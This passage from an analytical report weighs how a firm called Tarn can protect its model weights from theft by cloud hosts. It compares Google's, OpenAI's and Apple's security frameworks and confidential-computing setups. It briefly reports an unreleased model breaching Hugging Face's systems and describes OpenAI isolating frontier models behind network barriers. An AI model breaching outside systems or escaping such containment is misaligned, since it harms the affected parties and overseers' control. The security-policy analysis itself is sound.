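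The executive is the largest remaining risk, at $28 million a year. Tarn can reduce this a little by negotiating unlimited liability for deliberate theft and by spreading its most valuable work over hosts that do not sell a rival model, but it cannot remove the risk while the host owns the building. Tarn would still want C for the research model as soon as it can get it.

### When to reopen the decision

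Tarn should repeat the calculation at least once a year, and immediately after any event that could change an input by enough to reverse the answer:

- Researchers publish an attack on the TEEs that Tarn uses, particularly one that works remotely or forges attestations. This reduces the fall in the chance of success.
- A new generation of chips resists physical attack or reduces the slowdown.
- A host starts training a rival model, changes owner, or loses much of the revenue it earns from Tarn.
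- A host changes its terms on staff access, moves support work to new subcontractors, or begins to run the serving software itself.
- Tarn's key log shows a release that nobody can explain, or a host suffers a breach, even one that involves another customer.
- A court or legislature changes what a government can order a host to do in secret.
- Tests suggest that a model can now substantially speed up AI research or help with mass-casualty weapons.
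- The model's value falls below $14 billion, at which point B may no longer be worth its cost.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability and after another unreleased model breached Hugging Face's systems.

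### Google: more security for models that speed up research

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reaches a similar pattern of answers by a different method. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using levels based on RAND's.

| Capability | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights at the level of OC3 groups |
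| Serious help with cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defence could limit the damage, so the cost of more security is probably not justified |
| Manipulation at a harmful scale | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society could respond |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | Theft could have lasting effects, though the model alone is worth less than the whole system around it |
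| Full automation of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | A thief could quickly reach much more powerful systems |

Google added Level 2+, which extends RAND's SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for example through background checks and a dedicated insider-risk team. Google weighs security against "costs to innovation", as Tarn does when it subtracts the cost of B. Google also accepts exceptions, for instance if a model's security already matches that of similar models elsewhere. That is reasonable for harm to the public, since stealing a model adds less danger if an equally capable one is poorly guarded, but it does not reduce the developer's own commercial loss.

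The framework's security measures do not mention theft by an outside host. Google runs Gemini in its own cloud, so it has much less need to address this risk than Tarn does. The framework also does not explain how Google protects the weights of developers who rent from it.

Google's current flagship does not appear to require the two higher levels yet. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Google makes these judgements itself. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts level 2+ as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

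### OpenAI: protections without a named host

OpenAI depends on outside hosts, so its silence about them matters more. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. A similar distinction makes sense for Tarn's two models, because the research model would be dangerous if stolen, even before Tarn started selling its answers.

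OpenAI's governance framework lists encryption of unreleased weights at rest and in transit, approval by several people, detailed logs, and inspections of the "hosting infrastructure". The list is not exhaustive, but it omits encryption in use, which is what separates B from A. OpenAI screens "employees and contractors" to guard against insider threats but does not say whether a host's staff count. On this evidence, its published position is closest to A, though OpenAI may well have stricter private arrangements with Microsoft or Oracle.

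*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, asked OpenAI to state which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, as Anthropic then did. OpenAI has not named cloud providers in either category. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require services that host and run AI models to secure the systems they control. This proposal treats the host as a defender with legal duties, and such a law would help most against technicians, administrators and outsiders.

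OpenAI's newest measures mainly address a different threat, the model itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers that cut off the whole cluster. These barriers should also slow a thief who tries to send weights out over the internet, but they offer less protection against a host that controls the physical network or can remove a drive.

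### Apple: from its own machines to Google's

Apple is the nearest real example of B with added checks. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. When Apple introduced PCC in 2024, it ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own infrastructure (Help Net Security, *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*). In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some new work would run on Google Cloud.

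Apple kept the same five requirements for Google's machines, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The system must not retain a user's data after it answers a request, and technical controls must enforce its promises. Staff must have no special access to a running server. An attacker must not be able to single out one user, and outsiders must be able to check the software.

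Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe Google's side of the work in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. TEEs on Intel processors and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs isolate data while it is being processed, and Google's Titan chip checks that the server starts with the right software. Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Converge Digest adds that Apple's devices send requests only to software Apple has approved, and that Apple keeps a verifiable hardware inventory and relies on evidence from several vendors, not Google alone.

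A large company has therefore been willing to treat a host's administrators as untrusted while still relying on the host's buildings and hardware. But Apple designed PCC to protect users' requests, and the same controls protect weights only if the key that decrypts the weights also depends on them. Apple also has less reason to fear that Google will steal these models, because Apple built them with technology behind Google's Gemini. Tarn would be relying on the same protections against a host with a stronger motive for theft, on Intel processors from which researchers have already extracted attestation keys.
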